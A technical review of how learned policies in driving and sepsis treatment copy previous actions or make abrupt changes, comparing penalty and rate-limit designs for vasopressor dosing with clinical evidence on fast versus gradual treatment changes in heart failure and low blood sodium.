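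Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They also found that long histories often did little harm when the network design was suitable, and less harm as the data grew. When data were scarce, training one policy on histories of varying lengths helped. Copying is therefore avoidable in some robot tasks. However, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

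Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1 per cent of its planned paths ran into the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the model's internal representation, whether an obstacle was there. Removing the car's past motion from the inputs changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

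The written reasoning had little effect either. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The model did slow down somewhat for obstacles, so it was not purely copying, and it was capable of stopping. It hit the stopped car in 13 of 24 simulated drives that required braking, but a correction that steered the plan away from the obstacle, without retraining the model, prevented all 13 collisions.

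### Toxic mimicry in a sepsis model

A model that recommends sepsis treatment can repeat earlier doses, but it can also learn harmful patterns from past treatment, which Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao call *toxic mimicry* in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They compared two models trained on records from one Boston hospital. Both receive up to 24 hours of a patient's vital signs and test results, in four-hour steps, and recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. MedDT also receives the past doses and learns to imitate the doctors. HCT-RL does not receive past doses, and it learns by a form of conservative Q-learning combined with imitation.

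MedDT looked better by the usual measures, so Ren and Liao added a *counterfactual clinical audit*. They altered parts of patients' records and checked whether the recommended treatment changed in the direction that sepsis guidelines imply.

| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value of the policy | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Change in treatment after random changes to creatinine | 0.060 | 0.032 |
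| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Stronger response to low blood pressure when other signs also worsen | about none | yes |

Creatinine measures kidney function and should have little direct effect on these doses, so a smaller change is better. Lactate is a marker of shock that guidelines use to direct resuscitation. Ren and Liao set lactate to each of 15 levels, kept the rest of the record the same, and averaged the recommended treatment over all patients. HCT-RL's average rose at every step, by about 10 per cent in total. MedDT's fell by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the highest levels.

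Ren and Liao attribute the fall to end-of-life care. When doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, doctors withdraw vasopressors even though lactate may still be very high. The records don't label these decisions, so a model can learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. According to Ren and Liao, MedDT learned this pattern through the past doses.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate it from other possible causes. A model that sees only lactate and vital signs could learn the same association, because high lactate coincides with falling doses in the records. HCT-RL also differs from MedDT in its training signal and in how it estimates value. In the imitation part of its training, errors on doses above a small threshold count 21 times as much as errors on doses near zero. This alone would discourage it from learning to withdraw treatment.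 A clearer test would be to train the same model with and without past doses, then repeat the training without patients who received comfort care.

Simple copying can't explain the lactate result either. The audit left past doses unchanged, so a model that only repeated the last dose would have recommended the same treatment at every lactate level. MedDT's recommended treatment fell, so the model must have learned some response to lactate, directly or in combination with past doses.

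The audit has other weaknesses. Its lactate measure combines fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it can't show which of them MedDT reduced. A rank correlation of +1.00 shows only that treatment kept rising, and the rise was small. The records with altered lactate may describe unrealistic patients, who have had a day of severe shock but have the blood pressure and past doses of someone less ill. The lactate and blood pressure results come from a single training run of each model.

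In a second set of records from the same hospital, MedDT responded less strongly to falling blood pressure when other signs of shock worsened too, but Ren and Liao report no lactate result for these records. They treat the audit as a safety screen, and a model that passes it would still need clinical trials.

### Using the last action without copying it

A system can't avoid abrupt changes unless some part of it has access to the current dose. The dose also helps explain the patient's condition, unlike the brake light, which has no effect on the road ahead. If two patients have the same low blood pressure, but one is receiving no vasopressor and the other 0.30 micrograms of norepinephrine, the second is probably much sicker, because the pressure is low despite the drug. A model that isn't given the dose may recommend 0.10 for both, which would start treatment gently for the first patient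 and cut the second patient's dose by two thirds.

Adding the last dose, or the last dose change, to the state solves this problem but makes copying easier. Reinforcement learning does not remove the risk if it keeps the policy close to the recorded decisions. Conservative Q-learning, for example, penalises rare actions most, whether or not they helped. If doctors repeated the last dose in 95 per cent of cases and made one particular change in the other 5 per cent, the penalty would be 19α for a policy that always made that change and about 0.05α for one that always repeated the dose.

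Asking the model to predict the change in dose does not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues prove a related result for a small module that learns from a human operator's interventions to correct the actions of a larger model controlling a robot. If the module receives the larger model's action as an input, learning the correction is mathematically the same task as learning the operator's whole action from scratch. They therefore hide that action from the module and add it back afterwards. In a real socket-insertion task, the success rate rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent with two hours of human data. The same design would fall short for doses, because a model that always predicts zero change is still right 95 per cent of the time, whatever its inputs. It may be safer to let the model choose a dose from the patient's condition and have a separate rule limit the step from the current dose.

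### Telling justified continuity from copying

When most situations call for no change, average accuracy can't distinguish a model that copies the previous action from one that responds to the situation. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), going straight at the current speed did surprisingly well on a set of recorded drives. The driving benchmark NAVSIM therefore removes scenes that a constant-speed baseline already handles, as *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes.

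If the models in the hospital example were scored only on the 50 dose changes, the copying model would get 0 per cent and the responsive model 80 per cent. That would leave out the responsive model's 60 needless changes, so a developer should report both the share of changes caught and the share of steady periods left alone. Using either score means assuming that the doctors changed the dose at the right time, but they may have been late.

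Testers can avoid relying on the recorded action by using matched cases, which change the reason for acting but keep the past the same. Cercola and colleagues showed the model the same road with and without an obstacle. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) gave driving models the same past movement but different destinations, so continuing the old path could not be right every time.

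To test whether a sepsis model copies the previous dose, one could start with the records of two patients at their target blood pressure, one on 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine and the other on 0.30. Keeping both doses is reasonable here, so it doesn't suggest copying. One could then alter both records to show a sharp fall in blood pressure. If the model still keeps both doses, it is probably copying.

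Removing an input shows how much a trained model depends on it, but not whether that dependence is justified or an accident of training. In *WorldToken* (2026), 50 trained robot policies all had lower success rates when their available history was cut from ten steps to one or two. Training policies with short histories from the start recovered much of the loss, so the longer history was less necessary than the first result alone suggested.

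The predictability ratio that Torne and colleagues used can be near 1 even if a model changes its actions at the wrong times, as long as it changes them as often as the expert does. Calculating the ratio also requires a record of the model acting on its own, which for sepsis means using a simulator.

Deciding whether a response is justified requires a standard from outside the training data. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) uses physics and geometry to decide which objects should affect a car's plan. Ren and Liao use clinical guidelines as their standard. Guidelines are a weaker standard than physics because they describe how treatment should usually respond and can be wrong for an individual patient.

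## Penalties for abrupt changes, and the case of sepsis dosing

A developer can discourage abrupt changes by limiting how much each action may differ from the last or by penalizing the difference. The form of the penalty matters as much as its size, because some penalties lead to many small changes and others to rare large ones.

### Four ways to charge for change

Suppose a patient's dose is g away from the estimated optimum and the model changes it by m, both measured in units of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The estimated loss from the remaining gap is (g − m)². Without a penalty for changing the dose, the model closes the whole gap at once. The table shows the best change under each of four rules when the model looks only one step ahead, and the resulting doses for a patient who starts on 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

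| Rule | Best move | Next four doses if the optimum is 0.50 | Next four doses if the optimum is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 1 unit per step | g, but at most 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Proportional charge of 2m | g − 1, or 0 if g is below 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Squared charge of m² | g/2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.23, 0.24 |
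| Fixed charge of 4 for any change | g if g is above 2, otherwise 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

The rate limit applies no matter how wrong the model's estimates are. Under the three penalties, a large enough estimated gain outweighs the penalty for changing, and the largest estimated gains are the most likely to be too high. But a rate limit can delay treatment. If the patient's blood pressure has collapsed and 0.50 is the right dose, the patient waits four steps to get it, which is 16 hours at the AI Clinician's four-hour steps.

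A penalty equal to the square of the dose change favours gradual changes. Changing the dose by four units at once gives a penalty of 16, while four changes of one unit give a total of 4. But the penalty for a very small change is almost zero, so the model follows every small fluctuation in its estimate, and a nurse would have to adjust the pump at nearly every step.

A fixed penalty for each dose change creates a *band of inaction*, which here extends 0.2 micrograms on either side of the estimated optimum. The dose stays where it is unless it falls outside the band, in which case it moves all the way to the optimum. This kind of penalty suits burdens that come with every change, such as staff time, but it does little to prevent abrupt changes because it penalises one large change less than several small ones.

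A proportional penalty also has a band, 0.1 micrograms on either side, but a dose outside the band moves only to its edge. The total penalty is the same whether the model changes the dose at once or in stages, so it discourages unnecessary changes without favouring gradual ones.

A model that plans further ahead will change the dose to correct smaller gaps from the optimum, because it incurs the penalty once and benefits at every later step. If the optimum stays the same for 18 steps, the gap below which a fixed penalty prevents a change shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.05 micrograms. A penalty that seems strict for a single decision can therefore have little effect over a whole course of treatment.

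### Why the last dose must be part of the state

Once change has a price, the reward for a dose depends on the dose before it. With a proportional charge c, the value of giving dose a to a patient in state s whose last dose was b is

Q(s, b, a) = r(s, a) − c·|a − b| + γ · max Q(s′, a, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward before the penalty, and the last term is averaged over the possible next states s′. The dose a also appears in that term because it is the starting point for the next decision.

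If the state leaves out b, the model learns the average penalty over all the patients in that state, and that average can be useless. Suppose half of them are on no vasopressor and half are on 0.40 micrograms. The average change is 0.20 whether everyone gets 0.40, 0.20 or nothing. The penalty is the same for all three doses, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, although leaving each patient's dose unchanged would incur no penalty.

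Adding the last vasopressor dose, at five levels, to the AI Clinician's 750 states would produce 3,750 states, with fewer recorded cases in each. Adding it also makes copying easier.

### Learning when every trial is a change

Switching costs also slow learning for a system that has to try actions to find out how good they are. Theorists study this in the *adversarial bandit* problem. An adversary fixes all the losses in advance. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of k actions and sees only that action's loss. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss from picking the best single action in every round.

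Without switching costs, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds with k actions grows in proportion to √(Tk). *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves that with a fixed cost per switch, this regret grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and a few actions, that is roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. If the learner saw every action's loss in each round, regret would still grow at about √T even with switching costs, because the learner could find out about an action without switching to it.

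A simple strategy shows where the exponent comes from. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of length B and keeps one action throughout each block. It switches at most T/B times, and its regret from poor choices is about √(TB). Both quantities equal T^(2/3) when B is T^(1/3). With a million rounds, the learner would hold each action for 100. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refines the rate to (T/log T)^(2/3) and gives the example of a wireless monitor that loses reception whenever it changes channel.

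Sepsis models learn from fixed records, so the theorem does not describe their training. It more closely describes a doctor trying doses on one patient, although no adversary chooses the patient's responses. The block strategy suggests holding a dose long enough to learn from it before changing it again.

### Why sudden vasopressor changes are dangerous

Norepinephrine, a vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so the body responds almost immediately to a new dose. Jia and colleagues warn that reducing the dose rapidly can cause acute low blood pressure, and increasing it rapidly can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. They focused on vasopressors because intravenous fluids have a half-life of hours.

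*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, a 2021 follow-up by Jia, Lawton and colleagues, adds stroke, kidney failure and heart attack to the possible effects of a sharp drop in dose, and stroke, raised pressure in the skull and fluid in the lungs to those of a sharp rise. These lists come from clinical knowledge, not from outcomes the researchers measured.

In the follow-up, two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers also carried out a hazard analysis. They used SHARD, a safety-engineering method that applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect", to each flow of information in a system. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors. Four concern whether and when the patient gets the right drug, and one concerns an incorrect individual dose. The sixth is a sudden change between two consecutive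 doses, which a check on each dose alone would miss.

The team then worked backwards through the clinical workflow and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Some don't involve AI, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's calculation error. In another, the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because they trust the model too much. Five come from the model's design and training: inadequate patient features, a coarse reward, an unsuitable loss function, poorly tuned settings and unsuitable training data. The researchers turned these into requirements for the model, under the general requirement that sudden changes in its recommendations be "close to clinician practice".

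### The modified policy

For the original experiment, Jia and colleagues adapted a published sepsis model that uses a neural network to learn its values. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, each represented by its median dose: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms. The largest possible jump is therefore 0.786 micrograms, between no drug and the highest level. Clinicians usually consider a dose above 0.5 micrograms high.

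The researchers made two changes. They added the latest change in vasopressor dose to the patient's state, and they added a term to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises:

(target − Q)² + λ₁ · max(|Q| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|change| − 0.75, 0)

The first term is the usual error in the estimated values. The second, already part of the published model, discourages extreme values. The new third term applies when the recommended dose differs from the previous dose by more than 0.75, and λ₂ sets its strength.

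They then found each patient's largest one-step change in the records of 2,160 patients that they had kept out of training.

| | Doctors | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump of 0.786 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy removed more than three quarters of the largest jumps in dose, but three times as many patients had such a jump under it as under the doctors. In 2021, Jia and colleagues judged that this was close enough to clinical practice to meet their requirement. They had set no numerical limit, so the judgement is hard to check.

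The counts describe recommendations for patients whom doctors were treating. At each step, the model's recommendation was based on a condition that partly resulted from the doctors' doses. If the model had controlled the doses, its patients would have reached different states, and it could have made more or fewer jumps.

### Was the lost gain real?

The original policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was 3.74 points and the modified policy's was 0.91, about a quarter as large. There are several reasons to doubt that avoiding jumps is as bad for patients as this drop suggests.

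The original policy chose the doses with the highest estimates, so its score is more exposed to the optimizer's curse. Its extra jumps were also based on little evidence. If the largest jump was as rare in the training records as in the test records, only about 550 of the 20,938 training patients had one. Those patients were probably unusual in other ways, since a doctor who goes from no drug to a very high dose is likely facing an emergency.

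The comparison with the doctors also mixes two methods. Jia and colleagues calculated the doctors' score of 7.16 from the rewards in the records, but estimated the scores of both learned policies with a model of how patients respond, a method that tends to overestimate performance. If that model overrated both policies by 0.91 points, the modified policy would have no advantage over the doctors, though the gap of 2.83 points between the two learned policies would not change.

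If the evaluation missed harm from the jumps themselves, that harm could also explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, so 2.83 points correspond to roughly nine deaths in every 100 patients, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards along the way. The original policy gave the largest jump to 27 more patients in every 100 than the modified one did, so the jumps would have to kill about a third of those 27 to account for the whole gap.

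Some of the lost gain may have been real. A patient who is deteriorating quickly may need a high dose at once, and doctors sometimes made the largest jump. The modified policy also gave vasopressors much less often, 24 per cent of the time instead of 38. If the additional treatment was useful, the loss came from withholding it, not from smoother dosing. The published values have no confidence intervals, so even the modified policy's ranking above the doctors is uncertain.

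### What the penalty misses

The 0.75 threshold penalizes only changes between the lowest dose level and the highest. A jump from the second-lowest level (0.04) to the highest (0.786) is a change of 0.746, so it is not penalized, although it multiplies the dose by almost 20. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by recommending a token dose before a very large one. Jia and colleagues describe the modified recommendations as much smoother overall, but they report only how many changes were above 0.75 and how many were not.

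Even for the largest jump, the penalty may not work as the formula suggests. Training adjusts the network's parameters by following the slope of the loss, but a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change which dose has the highest estimated value (the *argmax*), and that is the dose the policy recommends. Suppose the highest dose has a value of 5.0 and the next best has 4.8. If an adjustment changes these to 4.99 and 4.81, the policy is closer to switching doses, but the recommended dose and the penalty stay the same. The penalty's slope is therefore zero, so it has no effect on the adjustments made in training.

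A developer can avoid this problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward, so that it enters the target for Q, or by replacing the single recommended dose with an average weighted by each dose's probability. Jia and colleagues describe their term as penalising the Q-values, so their code may do something that the published formula does not show. If the code follows the formula literally, the improvement must have come from the added feature or from chance differences between training runs. The researchers tested the feature and the penalty only together, so the effect of each is unknown. Training one model with only the feature and another with only the penalty would separate the effects.

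The added feature, the latest change in dose, does not by itself determine how far the next dose would be from the current one, because a change of zero is compatible with any of the five doses. It is useful only alongside the current dose, and the 2021 description lists vasopressors received among the model's inputs.

The 2021 work places the penalty within a wider *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument also includes pump alarms, nurses who question odd instructions, and an analysis of which patient features best predict the modified policy's recommendations. A score of organ failure was the best predictor. The analysis covers only whether the policy gives a vasopressor, not how much, so it provides no evidence about jumps in dose. The modified policy recommends fewer extreme jumps, but the researchers did not treat any patients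 with either policy, so the work does not show whether patients would do better.

### Building the limit into the actions

A hard limit avoids the argmax problem because the model never has a large jump among its options. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, tested this for norepinephrine. Instead of choosing a dose, one version of their model chooses a change in dose, such as −0.1, −0.05, 0, +0.05 or +0.1 micrograms. They added the current dose to the state so that the model's choice can depend on it.

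They tried this version with two maximum step sizes, 0.1 and 0.2. The same model also recommends whether to give vasopressin.

| | Largest step 0.1 | Largest step 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain per step over the doctors' actions | 0.136 | 0.511 |
| Decisions with vasopressin (doctors: 38.8%) | 12.4% | 97.3% |
| Agreement with doctors on norepinephrine | 17.7% | 11.7% |

The version with the looser limit has nearly four times the estimated gain, but it almost always gives vasopressin, while the version with the tighter limit rarely does. The limit applies only to the other drug, so it does not restrain vasopressin use. Only the version with the smaller step size had a conservative penalty on unfamiliar actions, so step size may not explain the whole difference.

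Zou and colleagues reported their largest improvements, more than threefold, for versions that choose a dose level directly, and did not include the stepwise versions in that evaluation. Their results show that a model can learn under a rate limit, but provide no reliable estimate of how much the limit reduces performance. They also capped norepinephrine at 0.5 micrograms, which rules out the very high doses behind the largest jumps in Jia and colleagues' work.

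### Penalising dangerous doses instead of changes

Jia later worked with designers of the AI Clinician on another approach. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous combinations of a patient's condition and a treatment. They subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever one of these occurred in the training records and retrained the model.

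| Patient's condition | Penalised treatment | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, with signs of low blood volume | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, with signs of too much fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

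This penalty avoids the argmax problem because it is part of the reward for a recorded action, but it does not depend on the previous dose. Without penalty, a patient with a blood pressure of 60 could go from no vasopressor to the highest dose, and one with a pressure of 80 could go from the highest dose to none.

Some of these penalties discourage continuity. Festor and colleagues suspect that when patients had high blood pressure on a very high vasopressor dose, doctors had sometimes left an earlier dose running by mistake. Their penalty discourages keeping that dose, while Jia and colleagues' penalty discourages stopping it in one step. Together, the penalties would favor reducing the dose in stages, which neither does alone.

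The retrained model made dangerous choices at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, compared with 20,079 for the original AI Clinician and 21,489 for the doctors. The 12 per cent reduction relative to the doctors is modest, given that the researchers had tuned the penalty by trial and error until it altered the policy. If the model still grouped patients into broad states, one possible reason is averaging, as with a missing last dose. When a state mixes patients above and below the blood pressure threshold, the penalty is averaged across them.

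The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' value was about 0. Festor and colleagues point out that some fall is inevitable, because the new reward includes the penalties. The values are hard to believe. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived.

The definitions of danger also have exceptions. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after bleeding around the brain. Some patients with untreated low pressure were probably receiving end-of-life care, even though the researchers had tried to exclude them.

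Penalising a drug's dose regardless of the patient's condition can encourage abrupt changes. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) subtracts an amount proportional to the vasopressor dose from the reward. This discourages overuse, but the model can remove the penalty fastest by stopping the drug at once. Only the expected effect on the patient's organs then favours reducing the dose gradually.

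### Learning the limit from doctors

Hand-written rules apply the same threshold to every patient. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) tried to learn the limits from doctors' records instead. They found that a standard reinforcement-learning model changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 micrograms in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 2.45 per cent for doctors.

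The method starts with a model that imitates doctors and predicts how patients respond. When given an unrealistically high reward as its target, this model generates courses of treatment that are likely to break the doctors' unwritten rules. A second network, the Constraint Transformer, then learns a penalty that is low for the doctors' treatment and high for the generated treatment. It takes the whole treatment history as input, so it can learn to penalise a dose that is too far from the previous one. Finally, a policy learns to maximise the reward while keeping the expected total penalty below a limit.

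The resulting policy never changed the dose by more than 0.10 micrograms, but it also never gave more than 0.11. Its doses were too low to allow a large jump, so the result does not show that it learned to approach high doses gradually. Fang and colleagues say the policy is not overly conservative, but they give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, and doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.27 per cent of cases. For a patient in severe shock, a limit of 0.11 could amount to withholding treatment.

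A simpler penalty, applied only to vasopressor doses above 1 microgram or very large amounts of fluid, did worse. The policy trained with it gave practically no vasopressor. That policy also made no sudden changes, so a count of sudden changes can be misleading on its own. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) scores policies for heart pumps by how much they change the pump's level of support, but it similarly warns that a score of zero is undesirable, because a patient can come off the pump only if the support goes down.

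Other results for the learned constraint are inconsistent. Fang and colleagues report that their policy's vasopressor doses typically differed from the doctors' by 1.13 micrograms, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. A policy whose doses stay between 0 and 0.11 can't be that much further from the doctors than one that always gives 0, so the figures can't describe the same policy on the same records and scale. Their policy also ranked best of ten under one method of estimating value and worst under another.

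The approach also assumes that doctors' treatment is the best available and stays within safety limits, an assumption Fang and colleagues list as a weakness. If doctors change doses slowly out of habit, the network learns that habit as a safety rule.

### How long is one step?

Any limit on the change between consecutive doses depends on the time between them. Suppose the dose rises by 0.4 micrograms, either evenly over four hours or all at once. The table shows the recorded doses in each case if the data keeps the highest dose in each time step, as the AI Clinician's data does.

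| | Largest change | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour steps, gradual or immediate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1 |
| One-hour steps, gradual | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| One-hour steps, immediate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1 |

With four-hour steps, no penalty can distinguish a safe, gradual rise in dose from a dangerous, immediate one. Some of the jumps that Jia and colleagues counted, including the doctors' own, may have been gradual increases within a single step. With one-hour steps, a rate limit or a penalty on the square of each change favours the gradual rise, but a fixed penalty per change favours the immediate one because it counts the gradual rise as four changes.

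A developer who shortens the time step also has to adjust the limit. A limit of 0.75 per step allows an average change of about 0.19 per hour with four-hour steps, but 0.75 per hour with one-hour steps. The developer also has to adjust the strength of a squared penalty, because the same steady rise incurs a quarter of the total penalty when the steps are one hour instead of four.

In Sun and Tang's comparison, the length of the time step made little difference to estimated survival. When they tested policies on four-hour records, using a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour, those trained with one-, two- and four-hour steps all scored about 94.9 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for the doctors. One-hour records made evaluation harder because they contain more decisions, which give a policy more chances to depart from what the doctors did. For the policy trained with one-hour steps, the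 effective sample was 48 patients on one-hour records and 163 on four-hour records.

Sun and Tang compared the policies' values and how often they chose each dose, not the changes between doses, so their results don't show whether shorter steps lead to smoother treatment. They do cite earlier work in which one-hour steps changed the learned policy considerably.

Shorter steps also make copying the last dose more accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 four-hour decisions with 50 dose changes, splitting each decision into four one-hour decisions leaves 50 changes among 4,000, so a model that always repeats the last dose is right almost 99 per cent of the time. Even one-hour steps are long for a drug with a half-life of minutes. If a pump stopped for ten minutes and restarted at the same dose, a record of each hour's highest dose would show no change.

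## Medical evidence on gradual and rapid changes of treatment

Researchers have compared the outcomes of fast and slow changes for some treatments other than vasopressors. The results favour speed for heart failure drugs and caution for long-term opioids, and are disputed for low blood sodium. In all three cases the doctor has already decided to make a change, so delay in reaching that decision is a separate problem.

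### Heart failure: large steps with frequent checks

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. Several groups of drugs prolong life, but they can also lower blood pressure too far, impair kidney function or raise blood potassium. Doctors have traditionally started one drug at a low dose, raised it as far as the patient could tolerate, and only then added the next. Malgie, Clephas and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF*, point out that this can take many months, although most trials of these drugs showed a benefit within two to four weeks. In a model they cite, based on the large trials, faster sequences prevented up to 47 hospital admissions or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients.

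The STRONG-HF trial tested a faster schedule for raising drug doses in 1,078 patients at 87 hospitals in 14 countries. All had been admitted for acute heart failure and were about to go home, and none was yet on full doses. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to usual care. For the other half, doctors raised three types of drug to half the full dose just before discharge and to the full dose two weeks later.

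| | Rapid increases | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 542 | 536 |
| On full dose at 90 days: renin-angiotensin inhibitor | 55% | 2% |
| On full dose at 90 days: beta-blocker | 49% | 4% |
| On full dose at 90 days: mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist | 84% | 46% |
| Any adverse event by 90 days | 41% | 29% |
| Death or readmission for heart failure within 180 days | 15.2% | 23.3% |

*Decongestion in Acute Heart Failure* (Bilgeri, Spitaler and colleagues, 2024) reports a risk ratio of 0.66 for death or readmission on the rapid schedule (95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.86). For every 12 patients on that schedule, one fewer died or returned to hospital, and for every eight, one more had an adverse event. Serious adverse events were about equally common in both groups.

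The groups differed in monitoring as well as speed. Patients on the rapid schedule saw the trial doctors one, two, three and six weeks after discharge, while the trial team did not see the others again until day 90. *Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission* (Cotter, Deniau and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules that applied at these visits. Doctors were not to raise the dose of two of the three drug types if systolic blood pressure was below 95, potassium was above 5.0 or kidney function was poor. They were to hold back the beta-blocker if a blood marker of heart strain had risen by more than 10 per cent since discharge. Patients were checked again one week after any dose increase.

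The final doses differed too. Few patients in usual care reached full doses of all three drugs within 90 days, so the trial compared a fast change with one that was mostly left unfinished. We can't tell from it how patients would have done on a gradual schedule that reached the same doses by week 12 with the same number of visits. The result supports the combination of speed, higher doses and close monitoring, so a hospital that copied only the speed would be going beyond the evidence.

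The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, and this could have influenced decisions about treatment and readmission. The trial stopped early because the benefit looked so large, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overestimate it, much as in the optimizer's curse. Malgie and colleagues add that the patients were receiving little treatment at the start and that many health systems could not provide such a strict schedule.

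Cotter and colleagues later analysed 515 patients in the rapid group. At two weeks, only 43 per cent were taking an average of at least 90 per cent of the full doses across the three drug types. Each additional 10 percentage points of the full dose was associated with an 11 per cent lower risk of death or readmission. But the doses were not assigned at random, because the safety rules kept them low in patients with low blood pressure or worsening heart strain.

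Unlike the rate limits in the sepsis models, the STRONG-HF schedule allowed large steps, but it required evidence that the patient had tolerated the previous one.

### Low blood sodium: what the limit is for

A healthy blood sodium level is 135 to 145 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and doctors usually call a level below 120 severe hyponatremia. When sodium falls, water moves into cells and the brain swells, which can cause seizures, coma and death. Brain cells reduce the swelling by getting rid of dissolved substances. *Hypotonic Hyponatremia* (Garrett, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid loss of sodium, potassium and chloride, followed by a loss of small organic molecules over as much as 48 hours. The cells are then adapted to diluted blood.

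If treatment raises sodium faster than the cells can take these substances back, water leaves the cells and they shrink. This can destroy the insulating layer around nerve fibres, an injury called *osmotic demyelination syndrome*, which can cause permanent brain damage. The Hospitalist's *Management of hyponatremia* explains that the syndrome usually appears after the patient's mental state has begun to improve. A doctor who judges the treatment by how the patient looks may therefore see progress while the harm is under way.

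Guidelines limit the daily rise to prevent the injury. Garrett and colleagues cite one set that allows 10 mmol/L in the first 24 hours and 18 in 48 hours, and another that allows up to 10 on the first day and 8 on each later day. Some targets are as low as 4 to 6 a day. Fralick and colleagues note that the common limit of 8 mmol/L is based on expert opinion and small observational studies.

### Low blood sodium: the dispute over deaths

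Several large studies since 2023 have found that patients whose sodium rose faster were less likely to die. *Rate of Sodium Correction and Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome in Severe Hyponatremia* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven cohorts, and a larger meta-analysis, *Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (2025), pooled 16. The largest single study of deaths, described in Kaiser Permanente's *Faster sodium correction tied to improved outcomes in patients with low sodium levels*, comes from 21 Californian hospitals. The researchers took each patient's fastest 24-hour rise and counted deaths within 90 days together with delayed neurological problems, so the measure covers harm from treatment that is too slow or too fast. A Swedish study, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, included patients with sodium levels up to 125.

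| Study | Patients | Outcomes with faster correction | Cases of osmotic demyelination |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 6,032 | Risk of death in hospital about half as high | 29 (0.48%); risk about four times as high with fast correction |
| 2025 meta-analysis | 11,811 | 32 fewer hospital deaths per 1,000 than with slow correction, 221 fewer than with very slow | No significant increase with fast correction |
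| Californian cohort | 13,988 | Death or neurological problem 5.6 points less common at 8–12 mmol/L a day and 9.0 points less common above 12, compared with below 8 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Swedish cohort | 7,600 | Not in the summary | 7 (0.09%), of whom 6 had a rise above 8 mmol/L a day |

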